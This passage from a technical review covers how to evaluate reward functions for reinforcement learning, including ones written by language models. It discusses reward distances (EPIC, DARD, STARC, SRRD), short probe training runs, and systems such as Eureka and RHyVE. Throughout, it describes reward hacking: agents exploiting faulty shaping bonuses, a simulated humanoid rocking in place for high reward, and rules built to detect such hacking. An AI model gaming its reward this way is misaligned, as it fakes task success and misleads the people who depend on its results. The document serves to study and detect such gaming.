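Mirage looks better than any learned reward on the random sample and perfect on the expert's, but policies trained on it do about as badly as the worst. Random actions rarely reach the mirage, and an expert has no reason to go there. The mixture exposes the fault because the expert's actions take the agent round the wall and the random ones then take it off course to the mirage. This worked because the mirage was within reach of such a detour. A tester who does not know where a fault is cannot be sure that the sample covers it.

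Comparing reward functions directly can also reveal faults that a training run would miss. Gleave and colleagues compare two rewards in a 3×3 grid, one of which heavily penalises falling off a cliff. Both rewards have the same best policy if the agent always moves where it intends, but if it sometimes slips, the cliff penalty makes a longer route better. Training without slipping would make the rewards look equivalent, but their EPIC distance is 0.27.

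### Impossible transitions

EPIC draws $S$ and $S'$ independently, so it needs rewards for moves that can never happen, such as jumping across a room. A learned reward may return almost any value for such a move, and generated code may not be able to score it at all. For example, the DoorKey function reads a description of the latest event from `event_text`, and the simulator does not write one for an impossible jump.

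Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called DARD that mostly avoids such moves. It draws next states from a model of how the world behaves:

$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big].$$

Here $S'$ is a state that can follow $s$, and $S''$ is one that can follow $s'$. The last term can still pair two states with no direct move between them, but they will be close together. The second step is the same as in EPIC.

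DARD and EPIC differ greatly in one of the two environments Wulfe and colleagues tested, where an agent has to avoid bouncing balls. They built a reward that matches a shaped version of the true one on possible moves and returns random noise on impossible ones. Policies trained on it did as well as those trained on the shaped reward. Its distance from the true reward was 0 under DARD but 0.64 under EPIC, nearly the value for unrelated rewards.

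With a simulated robot arm, EPIC ranked two learned rewards in the wrong order. It gave a distance of 0.165 to a reward whose policies earned 32.8, and 0.182 to one whose policies earned 82.3. DARD ranked them correctly, but its distances of 0.064 and 0.050 differ too little to show how much worse the first reward was. DARD is also unreliable when neighbouring moves all have similar rewards, because small errors then dominate the comparison. Such similarity is common in robotics, where each time step is short. Wulfe and colleagues did not prove a bound on regret.

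### STARC: bounds from both sides

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023), short for Standardised Reward Comparison, defines a family of distances with stronger guarantees. These distances also ignore a difference that EPIC and DARD count, even though it cannot affect behaviour. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability. A reward of 1 for reaching either state has the same average as a reward of 2 for one and 0 for the other, so every policy has the same expected return under both rewards.

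One way to standardise a reward $R$ is

$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^{\pi}(s) + \gamma V^{\pi}(S')\big],$$

where $S'$ is the random next state and $V^\pi(s)$ is the average return from $s$ under some fixed policy $\pi$, such as random actions. The tester then divides the result by its size, which removes scaling, and measures the distance between the two standardised rewards.

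The guarantee concerns the worst case. Among all pairs of policies in which the generated reward ranks the second at least as high as the first, let $W$ be the largest trusted return that anyone could lose by moving from the first to the second. Let $B$ be the gap between the best and worst possible trusted returns. For every STARC distance $d$ there are positive constants $L$ and $U$ such that

$$L\,d \;\le\; \frac{W}{B} \;\le\; U\,d.$$

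A small distance therefore guarantees a small loss, and a large distance means a large loss is possible. The constants depend on the environment, and the proof assumes finitely many states and actions.

| Distance | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Yes, but not as a share of $B$ | No |
| DARD | None proved | No, in some environments |
| STARC | Yes | Yes |

EPIC's bound grows with the size of the rewards, and that size may have little to do with the returns. For example, two rewards could share enormous values on impossible moves but have opposite values on every possible move. Their EPIC distance would be small, but a policy trained on one would be the worst possible policy for the other.

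In an experiment with 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable STARC distance. Changing how size and distance were measured raised STARC's correlation to 0.873 in one case and lowered the correlation for EPIC's standardised rewards to 0.052 in another.

STARC is harder to estimate in large environments. On a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance between the true reward and a potential-shaped version of it was 0.90, when it should have been 0. The estimate was 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for an opposite one. The three rewards were ranked correctly, but a tester who rejected every reward beyond a distance of 0.5 would have rejected one equivalent to the true reward.

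### When most transitions are missing

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) examines the case where the tester has rewards for only a small share of transitions. A 10×10 grid has at least 10,000 pairs of start and end squares, but fewer than 400 of them are possible moves for an agent that moves one square at a time.

EPIC's averages become unreliable when transitions are missing from the data. In a small test, researchers shaped a constant reward with random potentials and calculated the standard value of one transition, which should have been the same every time. Its standard deviation was 0 with complete data, 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with 77% missing.

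Their own distance, SRRD, averages only over moves that follow the pattern of the sample, then adds four more terms to cancel the remaining shaping. When the sample lacks only moves that do not fit this pattern, the proven limits on the leftover shaping for SRRD, DARD and EPIC are in the ratio 1:2:3. In a 20×20 grid where agents could move only to neighbouring squares, EPIC did little better than comparing rewards without removing shaping, and SRRD did much better than both.

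The team also used the distances to identify which agent a reward came from. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 comparisons. Its advantage was largest for hand-written rewards with added potential-based shaping, which SRRD removes.

Missing data is less of a problem if both rewards are code, because the tester can run them on any transition the simulator can produce. SRRD is more useful when the trusted reward exists only as a record, such as scores that people gave to past attempts.

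### Small error, large regret

A simpler test would be to run both functions on the same data and measure the average difference between their rewards. Fluri and colleagues proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024) that if the data include every combination of state and action, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed level of error, there are datasets on which a reward meets that level and still has a best policy with high regret.

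How low the average error must be depends on the rarest behaviour in the data. The earlier example was a DoorKey function with a bonus of 10 for every drop action. If the data contain one drop in 10,000 steps, the average error is only 0.001 per step, but the best strategy is to drop repeatedly and never open the door. At $\gamma = 0.99$, even a bonus of about 0.007 per drop is enough to beat the 0.72 that Solve earns from the built-in reward. With the same data, ruling out just this one fault would require an average error below about 0.0000007.

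The theorem assumes that training finds the best policy for the faulty reward, and it shows what can happen rather than what usually happens. Fluri and colleagues also found that the problem can persist when training penalises the policy for moving away from a starting policy, as is common with language models. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) reports from related experiments with language models that a reward model's accuracy alone is not always enough to predict whether training will over-optimise it.

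### How rarely one reward can safely replace another

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when an imperfect reward, or *proxy*, is completely safe to optimise. They call two rewards *hackable* if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi'),$$

where $J$ is a policy's average return. If no such pair exists, an improvement on the proxy can never make the true return worse.

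In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 point to the robot's owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot follows a fixed plan. Ignoring the kitchen changes the difference in score between two plans by at most 1 point, which is never enough to reverse their order.

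The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. The proxy gives them 1 and 0.5 points, but the owner would give them 1 and 1.5.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues proved that the same thing happens in general. If the agent can use any policy, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. The proof is simplest if the agent can choose randomly between two policies at the start. If two rewards are unhackable and neither gives every policy the same return, some policy is best under both and some policy is worst under both. Under each reward, any other policy $\pi$ has the same return as some mixture of the best and worst policies. If that mixture contains 40% of the best policy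 under one reward and 60% under the other, a mixture with 50% beats $\pi$ under the first reward and loses to it under the second, so the rewards are hackable. The two percentages must therefore be equal for every policy, so both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

The theorem still holds when only policies within a fixed margin of the best return are considered, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. But for a finite list containing at least two policies that behave differently, every reward has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. A developer might therefore be safe using a proxy only to choose among ten finished policies, but has no such assurance when using it to train a new one.

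The theorem assumes finite environments and rewards that depend only on the current step. Its definition is also very strict, as the team acknowledges, since a single reversed pair counts even if the difference is tiny or training would never encounter it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls this standard "clearly too restrictive" and argues that a definition of reward hacking should set a threshold for how low the true reward has to fall.

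Even the DoorKey function without its forward bonus is hackable by the strict definition. It gives 0.35 to Quit, which always opens the door and never reaches the goal. A policy that solves the task 10% of the time and otherwise spins gets only 0.11, although the built-in reward ranks it higher. Yet agents trained with similar hand-tuned bonuses solved the task every time, so hackability shows only that a reward could mislead training.

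Limiting how far training goes can also reduce the risk. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains why geometrically. Training first moves straight in the direction of the proxy, which also raises the true reward if the two roughly agree. When it reaches the limits of what any policy can do, it has to turn and move along them, and the true reward may then fall. The paper proposes an early stopping rule to end training before this happens.

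### What remains without a reference

All these comparisons need a trusted reward, and people usually ask a language model to write a reward because they don't have one. Some do have a sparse reward, such as DoorKey's, and want a version that is easier to learn from. But a shaping reward that doesn't follow the potential-based formula will be at some distance from the sparse reward even if it trains good policies. A reward that is exactly equivalent to the sparse one may also be just as hard to learn from.

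This may be why the distance has not worked well on generated rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares systems that use language models to write and revise rewards, measured the EPIC distance between generated rewards and the benchmarks' own. The distance did not predict how well the trained policies scored (correlations of −0.08 and 0.08). The trusted reward may also be faulty. In the same paper, a simulated humanoid earned a high reward on a walking or crawling task by hopping backwards or rocking in place. A generated reward at distance 0 from the benchmark's would have the same fault.

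The distances are still useful for research on benchmarks with known rewards. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends them for datasets that contain the true rewards, because computing them doesn't require training policies. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) used them on four robot tasks. Its learned rewards were between 0.47 and 0.54 from the hand-written ones, while those of one older method were between 0.70 and 0.71. An unrelated reward has a distance of about 0.71, so the older method's rewards were almost unrelated to the hand-written ones. The new method's distances correspond to correlations of about 0.42 to 0.56.

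A system can find near-duplicates among generated candidates without a trusted reward. Two functions with the same logic but different variable names have a distance of 0, so the system can train a policy on one and skip the other. Duplicates may be common in systems that revise their rewards, because most generated functions are weighted sums, and *A Bird's-Eye View* suggests that later revisions mainly adjust the weights.

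Gleave and colleagues also propose grouping similar rewards and treating larger groups as more likely to be correct, because several methods produced similar rewards. This is reasonable when different methods learn the rewards from different data, but less so for a batch from one language model, because the candidates may share a mistake.

Before discarding a reward function as a duplicate, a system should check whether the two functions differ in shaping. DoorKey's built-in reward and the version with the distance-based potential have an EPIC distance of 0, but only the second guides the agent before it reaches the goal.

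## Short training runs as a test of the reward

A *probe run* tests a reward function by training a new policy on it for a short time and measuring the policy with the task metric. The developer usually discards the policy afterwards. The run can reveal whether an agent makes progress with the reward, and this progress may differ greatly between two functions at an EPIC distance of 0. It can also expose behaviour that nobody thought to include in a ranking test, because the agent searches for high returns.

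The most useful comparison is between the return under the generated reward and success on the task. If the return is high but the agent rarely succeeds, it may be collecting shaping rewards without finishing the task. If both are low, the reward may be too weak to learn from, or the agent may need more training.

### Probe, diagnose, revise

Wang and colleagues built a system around this comparison. It trains policies with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. For the MiniGrid tasks, the loop works as follows:

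1. The generator writes a reward function, and a sandbox checks that it runs.
2. PPO trains a new policy on the function for 500 episodes.
3. If the policy succeeds in at least 95% of attempts, the loop ends.
4. Otherwise, the system applies fixed rules to the results. It sends the generator the old code, the success rate, the mean return and any warnings, and the generator revises the function.
5. After at most three probes, PPO trains another new policy for 3,000 episodes.

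The last revision goes to full training without a probe. With all three probes, the process uses 4,500 episodes, 50% more than a single full run.

| Warning | When it fires |
|---|---|
| Possible reward hacking | Mean return above 0.5 and success below 20% |
| Shaping too weak | Mean return below 0.1 and success below 10% |
| Learning plateau | Success between 10% and 70%, with less than 5 points of improvement, after more than 1,000 episodes |

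The plateau warning can never fire in a 500-episode probe, so only the other two matter here.

The rules are based on three types of failure that Wang and colleagues found when they read generated functions. In *reward flooding*, rewards given at every step outweigh the reward for finishing. The forward bonus in the DoorKey example comes from one such case, in which the agent succeeded about 5% of the time. In *interface misunderstanding*, the function uses an action number or variable with the wrong meaning. No warning covers this failure, but a full description of the interface largely prevents it. *Weak shaping*, where the bonuses are too small to guide the agent, was rarer and hard to distinguish from a training failure.

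The hacking warning would fire on the DoorKey function almost immediately. An agent needs 26 forward moves to earn more than 0.5 from the bonus, and a random agent makes about 91 in a 640-step episode, for a return of about 1.8. The warning would be correct, but it would be triggered by the size of the bonus rather than by anything the agent had learned.

A sound reward function can trigger the same warning. Suppose it gives 0.5 the first time the agent picks up the key and 0.5 the first time it opens the door. An agent that has learned to open the door but not yet to reach the goal gets a return of 1.0 and a success rate of zero. It has learned most of the task, but its return and success rate look like those of an agent that is exploiting the reward.

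### One function through three revisions

Wang and colleagues describe one DoorKey run in detail. The first reward function gave one-time bonuses for the key and the door, plus 0.01 for every step the agent held the key before opening the door. After 500 episodes, the agent succeeded 29% of the time. The generator then removed the holding bonus and rewarded the agent for getting further to the right than before, which raised success in the next probe to 67%. Larger bonuses and more rewards for exploration raised it to 78%.

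The last revision removed the exploration rewards and added a penalty for staying still for more than 60 steps. The policy trained on this version succeeded 99% of the time, but it trained for six times as many episodes as the probe policies, so some of the rise from 78% may come from longer training.

Under the published thresholds, none of the warnings could have fired at 29%, 67% or 78%, so the generator probably removed the holding bonus for another reason. Every request for a revision also contained a fixed list of common mistakes, which began with an instruction not to add per-step bonuses.

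### Results and controls

The main experiment used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the generator and ten random seeds per task. A seed fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the policy's initial weights. Here are the success rates on five of the nine MiniGrid tasks:

| Task | Built-in reward only | One generated function | After refinement | Hand-tuned bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8x8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
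| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

Refinement helped most on DoorKey and KeyCorridor, where the agent must find a key to get into a locked room. On LavaGap and FourRooms, where the agent mainly has to find a way across the grid, agents did better without a generated reward.

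Refinement also used more training, so Wang and colleagues gave the other methods 4,500 episodes too. The extra training made almost no difference on DoorKey, where success was 4.7% with the built-in reward and 57.9% with one generated function. On KeyCorridor, it raised success with one generated function to 54.8%, so longer training accounts for about two fifths of the apparent gain from refinement.

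The two methods also differed in their prompts, because only the refinement prompt listed common mistakes. To find out which part of the feedback mattered, Wang and colleagues removed it in stages:

| Feedback to the generator | DoorKey-8x8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Results, fixed list of mistakes, and warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Results and fixed list | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Results only | 68.6% | 11.5% |

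Full feedback was clearly better than results alone. The benefit of adding the warnings is uncertain, because neither difference between the first two rows was statistically significant. On DoorKey, a single seed that scored 1% without the warnings and 100% with them accounts for 9.9 of the 10 points between the two averages.

#### Giving the first attempt the same advice

The list of mistakes does not depend on any probe, so a developer can put it in the first prompt. In a stricter comparison, Wang and colleagues included both the list and a complete description of the interface in that prompt. Each refined function started from the one-shot method's code, and both methods used the same training seeds.

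| Generator | Task | First function | Refined | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | DoorKey-8x8 | 79.2% | 94.6% | +15.4 (−5.5 to 43.8) |
| Haiku 4.5 | KeyCorridor | 52.1% | 46.5% | −5.6 (−40.3 to 30.5) |
| Opus 5 | DoorKey-8x8 | 91.1% | 99.9% | +8.8 (−0.3 to 26.7) |
| Opus 5 | KeyCorridor | 84.2% | 99.9% | +15.7 (3.7 to 29.4) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DoorKey-8x8 | 99.5% | 99.6% | +0.1 (−0.8 to 1.3) |
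| DeepSeek V4 Pro | KeyCorridor | 62.7% | 77.9% | +15.2 (−25.1 to 51.9) |

None of the six differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This is weak evidence that refinement does not work, because some of the tests had little chance of detecting an effect. For Opus 5 on KeyCorridor, four seeds improved and the other six tied. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if each nonzero difference were equally likely to be positive or negative. With only four such differences, the smallest possible p-value is 2/2⁴ = 0.125, which rises to 0.75 after correction for six comparisons, so no result with six ties could have been significant.

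#### Choosing instead of repairing

A developer can also use probes to choose among independent functions without revising any of them. When Wang and colleagues generated three functions, ran a probe on each and fully trained on the best, success on DoorKey was 92.3%. Single functions there tended to work almost perfectly or hardly at all. If each has a 58.3% chance of working, the chance that at least one of three works is

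$$1-(1-0.583)^3 \approx 92.7\%.$$

The measured result is almost the same, which suggests that the probes nearly always identified a working function when one existed. On KeyCorridor, the same method reached 60.1% and refinement reached 86.7%, though with ten seeds this difference could be due to chance.

Another control generated two functions, selected one after a probe, and tested two revisions made without warnings. With the same number of model calls and episodes as refinement, it reached 98.4% on DoorKey and 61.7% on KeyCorridor, compared with 94.6% and 46.5% for refinement with warnings. Neither difference was significant, but the results give no reason to prefer the more elaborate diagnosis.

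### When the warnings are wrong

Wang and colleagues also removed one rule at a time and repeated the experiment with three seeds. Without the hacking warning, success on KeyCorridor rose from 71% to 100%, while on DoorKey it hardly changed (93% and 95%). They concluded that the warning had raised false alarms on KeyCorridor and led the generator to damage working functions. This is plausible because an agent in KeyCorridor can earn bonuses for intermediate steps long before it completes the task.

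The evidence is thin, though. KeyCorridor success fell from 71% to 18% after the plateau rule was removed, even though that rule could not fire. Random variation must have produced this 53-point drop, so it could also have produced a 29-point rise. If the hacking warning fires too easily, raising its threshold should help, but in another experiment success fell from 74% at a threshold of 0.3 to 53% at 0.5 and 48% at 1.0. Average KeyCorridor success with the default settings ranged from 35% to 87% across different parts of the study.

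The false alarms are much clearer on robot running tasks. Wang and colleagues tested HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner) and Hopper in the MuJoCo physics simulator. These tasks reward speed and have no definition of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero for every run. Because returns were around 2,000 despite this zero success rate, the hacking warning fired in every round, which led the generator to remove useful parts of the reward.

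The team replaced the rule with one that compares returns in the two halves of the probe. It warns that the return is declining if the second half is more than 10% lower, or stagnating if it changes by less than 5%. This stopped the false hacking warnings but did not clearly improve the robots:

| Method | HalfCheetah return | Hopper return |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's default reward | 1,864 | 453 |
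| One generated function | 2,190 | 485 |
| Refinement with the faulty warning | 2,040 | 525 |
| Refinement with the new rule | 2,215 | 472 |

Hopper mostly needed more training. With 1,600 episodes instead of 1,000, the default reward gave a return of 882. A rule based only on the trend in the generated reward also cannot detect reward hacking, because the return rises as an agent gets better at exploiting the reward.

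Longer probes may help. On KeyCorridor, the final policies succeeded 40% of the time after 500-episode probes and 100% after 800-episode probes. This comparison also used only three seeds for each length.

### A bad reward or bad luck

A low score in one probe may come from the reward function or from an unlucky training run. To separate them, Wang and colleagues took five generated functions and five seeds, and trained a policy on all 25 combinations. They treated each result as a sum:

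$$J_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + e_{ij}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $a_i$ is the effect of reward function $i$ and $b_j$ is the effect of seed $j$. The remainder, $e_{ij}$, includes the effect of functions that work only with certain seeds. If one function fails with every seed while another always succeeds, the difference is due to the reward rather than the seed, and the reverse is true if all the functions do well with one seed and badly with another.

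The variance of the 25 results can then be divided among the three sources:

| Task | Reward function | Seed | Remainder | 95% interval for the reward's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8x8 | 96% | 0% | 4% | 66–100% |
| KeyCorridor | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0–90% |
| Reacher | 19% | 23% | 57% | 0–70% |
| Hopper | 7% | 30% | 63% | 0–63% |

If a reward function fails in one training run on DoorKey, it will probably fail again, so it makes sense to revise the code. On Hopper, though, one bad run is hardly evidence against the function.

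These shares also give a rough idea of how many runs a fair comparison needs. If the reward function accounts for a share $s$ of the variance in single runs, its share of the variance in averages over $n$ runs with different seeds is

$$\frac{s}{s+(1-s)/n}.$$

For this to reach 80%, DoorKey needs one run per function, KeyCorridor four, Reacher 17 and Hopper 51. Using the same seeds for every function cancels the seed effect and reduces the number Hopper needs to about 35. These estimates are very uncertain, as the intervals show. They also come from full training, so short probes could be noisier.

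### RHyVE: comparing rewards from one checkpoint

A probe that starts from scratch tests the reward on an untrained policy. But some rewards may become useful only once the policy has acquired basic skills. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RHYVE*, proposed a test that takes this into account. It saves a *checkpoint* partway through training, makes one copy for each candidate reward, and trains each copy briefly on its own reward. It then scores all the copies with the same task metric:

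$$J_t^{(L)}(h_k) = \text{Eval}\big(\text{Train}(z_t, h_k, L)\big).$$

Here $z_t$ is the checkpoint after $t$ updates, $h_k$ is a candidate reward and $L$ is the number of further updates. The checkpoint includes the policy and the state of the learning algorithm. All the copies start from the same checkpoint, so no candidate gets a worse start than another. The winner's *margin* is its lead over the second-best candidate.

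Wu and colleagues repeat the comparison several times at each checkpoint. They consider a result informative if the same reward wins at least 75% of the repeats and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the margin is above 0.01. Comparing three rewards at four checkpoints, with 400 updates per run, takes 4 × 3 × 400 = 4,800 updates, not counting repeats.

#### When the ranking becomes reliable

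The main test was FrankaCabinet, in which a robot arm opens a cabinet. The three candidates were a dense reward for early progress, one close to the real task and an alternative for later training. The table gives the most frequent winner (here called A, B or C) and how often it won:

| Checkpoint | 50 further updates | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | A, 75% | A, 50% | A, 50% | A, 50% |
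| 1,000 | B, 100% | C, 50% | C, 100%, informative | C, 100%, informative |
| 1,500 | B, 75%, informative | B, 100%, informative | C, 50% | C, 100%, informative |
| 2,000 | B, 50% | B, 50% | C, 50% | C, 100% |

No comparison was informative at the first checkpoint, where the mean margins ranged from 0.00007 to 0.016. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the still-weak policy, which had not reached the states where the rewards differ. A developer who discarded B and C at this point might lose the best reward.

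However, waiting for a better policy is not enough, since none of the comparisons at 2,000 updates was informative either. At 1,500 updates, short and long comparisons both met the standard but produced different winners, B and C. Which one is best therefore depends on how much further the developer plans to train, and a repeatable result may not hold for longer runs.

#### Switching rewards during training

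These results suggest using one reward early and another later. Wu and colleagues compared several such schedules on FrankaCabinet, with eight seeds each:

| Training | Peak success | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| Task-like reward throughout | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| The same, with extra training equal to the cost of the comparisons | 0.339 | 0.019 |
| Dense reward for 50 updates, then the task-like reward | 0.389 | 0.163 |
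| Dense reward for 100 updates, then the task-like reward | 0.233 | 0.089 |

The 50-update warm-up gave the highest peak success, and its policies lost less of their skill by the end of training. It did better than the task-like reward alone on five of the eight seeds, but the difference in peak success was not significant (p = 0.305). Extra training closed about 70% of the gap in peak success but none of the gap in final success.

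The connection between the checkpoint test and this schedule is also weak. If the paper measures the switch and the checkpoints in the same units, as it seems to, the switch came long before the first informative checkpoint, so Wu and colleagues could not have used those comparisons to choose it. They chose the schedule on three seeds and tested it on the other five, which at least guards against choosing it for its test results. On those five, the peak averaged 0.394 with the warm-up and 0.259 without it.

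The benefit of the warm-up varied between two sets of rewards written by language models. In a set with minimal filtering, the warm-up raised peak success from 0.211 to 0.639. In a lightly curated set, peak success rose from 0.145 to 0.207, but training without a warm-up had done better on the three seeds used for selection. Switching rewards automatically in response to recent scores did worse than using one reward throughout, with peaks between 0.05 and 0.11.

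Wu and colleagues recommend the method only for a few candidates. With ten rewards on FrankaCabinet, it identified the best reward half the time and took more than three times as long as it did with three. The method also requires a task that the agent can partly learn. On a cube-stacking task, all the schedules failed, so there was nothing to rank.

### How far early results carry over

Both kinds of probe save time only if early results predict later ones. *ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the danger with one reward that improves the policy quickly but then plateaus, and another that starts slowly but overtakes it. Its system gives each candidate its own policy and trains one policy at a time, in slices of about 1% of a normal run. After each slice, it uses the task's own score to decide which policy to train next, so it never bases its final choice on one early probe.

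This is a version of the *multi-armed bandit* problem, in which a gambler must choose between trying new slot machines and returning to the best one so far. Across several simulated robots, the selection rules that kept exploring did best on average. Rules that committed early did worse but still beat the usual method, which trains every candidate for the same length of time. At the largest budget, the system's task score was 56% higher than the usual method's. However, Zhang and colleagues' improved mathematical guarantee assumes that the best reward has the highest cumulative score at every stage, so it does not cover the slow starter in their example.

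*EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026), which designs rewards for robots that move through crowds, relies more heavily on early results. It first uses a ranking test on stored trajectories, then trains small policies for 8,000 steps, and finally trains full policies for 10 million steps. The success rate rose from 90.1% with rewards from the first stage alone to 92.9% after the second and 93.2% after the third.

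These results suggest that the small policies gave useful feedback, but not that they ranked the rewards correctly. Zhao and colleagues cite the similar distributions of scores at each stage as evidence that early rankings carry over. But two sets of scores can have identical distributions even if the best reward in one is the worst in the other. A rank correlation between the stages would directly test whether the rankings carry over. Zhao and colleagues say in their method section that they computed one, but they present only the distributions in their results.

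Results from a trained checkpoint may also fail to carry over to a new policy. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues found in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) that a reward learned alongside one policy can fail to train another from scratch. A reward that ranks first in RHyVE's comparison may depend on skills the policy already has. Anyone who wants to reuse it should also try it on a new policy, as Wang and colleagues do in their full training runs.

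### What a reward prefers and how fast an agent learns from it

Gleave and colleagues judge a reward separately from the policies trained on it, because a bad policy may result from the algorithm rather than the reward. Knox and colleagues do the same, using eight sanity checks. But Wu and colleagues found that the most useful reward can depend on the policy's current skill.

The two views are compatible because they concern different properties. A reward's preferences, meaning which behaviour gets the higher return, do not depend on the learner, but how fast an agent learns from the reward does. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) reports an experiment in which about 5,000 of 10 million random reward functions had the intended best policy. The researchers trained agents on these correct functions and compared how often each agent chose the right action, treating speed of learning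 as separate from correctness.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, give this distinction a mathematical form for language models. A reward's *accuracy* is the share of pairs of answers that it ranks correctly. Its *reward variance* measures how much the scores differ among the answers that the current policy $\pi$ is likely to give:

$$\text{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(y)-r(y'))^2\big].$$

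Training is slow when all the likely answers get nearly the same score. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to improve by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to $\text{Var}^{-1/3}$, where Var is the variance of the scores. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore multiplies this lower bound by ten. Even a perfectly accurate reward can be arbitrarily slow to learn from if it separates only answers that the policy almost never gives. They also proved that which of two rewards works better can depend on the starting policy. *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports related experiments in which agents learned faster from rewards that adapted to their current policies.

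Razin and colleagues tested their theory by training a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on seven rewards. One served as the true reward. Another ranked all the answers as the true reward did but gave them more similar scores, and training on it improved the model more slowly than training on less accurate rewards. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers. A combination of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. With longer training on the less accurate rewards, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

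The same quantities help to explain DoorKey, although the theorems concern language models. Suppose a random agent reaches the goal once in 1,000 episodes, for a reward of 0.5, and picks up the key in a fifth of them. Over a 640-step episode, each part of the reward then has this variance:

| Part of the reward | Variance of its total per episode |
|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | 0.00025 |
| Picking up the key, 0.2 | 0.0064 |
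| Moving forward, 0.02 each time | 0.031 |

The key bonus gives the agent about 25 times as much variation in reward to learn from as the goal does. The faulty forward bonus gives it even more, so the agent learns quickly, but it learns to move forward as often as possible. High variation is useful only when the reward ranks behaviours correctly.

After a failed probe, a developer can often tell which property is at fault by comparing the return of a known successful trajectory with the trained agent's return. The faulty DoorKey function gives a higher return for pushing against a wall than for reaching the goal, so more training would only reinforce the failure. The built-in reward gives the right behaviour a higher return, but the agent needs better shaping, more exploration or a longer run to find it.

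## Judging the policy after full training

After the checks that take less compute, a developer can train a policy on the reward function for as long as the task requires and measure how well the policy performs. Many systems use this check to choose among generated reward functions as well as to approve the final one.

### Eureka: choosing rewards by their results

Ma and colleagues built Eureka around this idea in 2023. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions for a task. The system trains a policy on each one that runs, scores the policies with the task metric $F$, and keeps the function whose policy scored highest. GPT-4 then writes 16 revisions of that function, and the cycle repeats for a total of five rounds. Eureka runs five independent searches per task, so it may train up to 400 policies to find one reward function.

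Between rounds, the generator receives the value of each reward component at several points during training, along with the task metric. For the faulty DoorKey function, a single success rate would show only that something was wrong. The component values would show the forward bonus rising towards 12.8 per episode, before discounting, while the reward for reaching the goal stayed near zero.

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with ten kinds of simulated robot. Its rewards matched or beat expert-written rewards on all nine tasks in one benchmark and 15 of 20 in another. According to the paper's abstract, Eureka "outperforms" experts on 83% of the tasks. That equals 24 of 29, so the figure seems to include ties. The average improvement was 52% on a scale normalised to the experts' results. When the generator received only the task metric, without the component values, the average score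 on the nine-task benchmark fell by 28.6%.

The comparison was fair in two respects. The training settings had been tuned for the experts' rewards, and each final reward function was used to train five new policies, so one lucky run could not decide the result. However, the same metric guided the search and measured its success, so a fault in it would have affected both.

Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the experts' rewards, and a few correlated negatively but still produced much better policies. A check for similarity to the experts' rewards might have rejected them.

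### What later systems changed

Later systems mostly keep this loop and change parts of it. REvolve maintains several groups of reward functions instead of revising only the best one. ROSKA starts each new policy partly from the best earlier policy, which reduces the training needed. DrEureka also has the generator vary the simulator's physics, then compares the resulting policies on a real robot. RDA replaces the task metric with a vision-language model that scores images from each attempt.

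*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six published systems, five of which trained 40 policies per search. REvolve did best on three of four groups of tasks, and there was otherwise little to choose between the systems. The paper also tested 30 individual design choices on nine tasks and found that only four clearly helped:

- giving the generator a history of four turns
- summarising the feedback
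- using task success as the score
- judging each policy at the point in training where its own reward was highest

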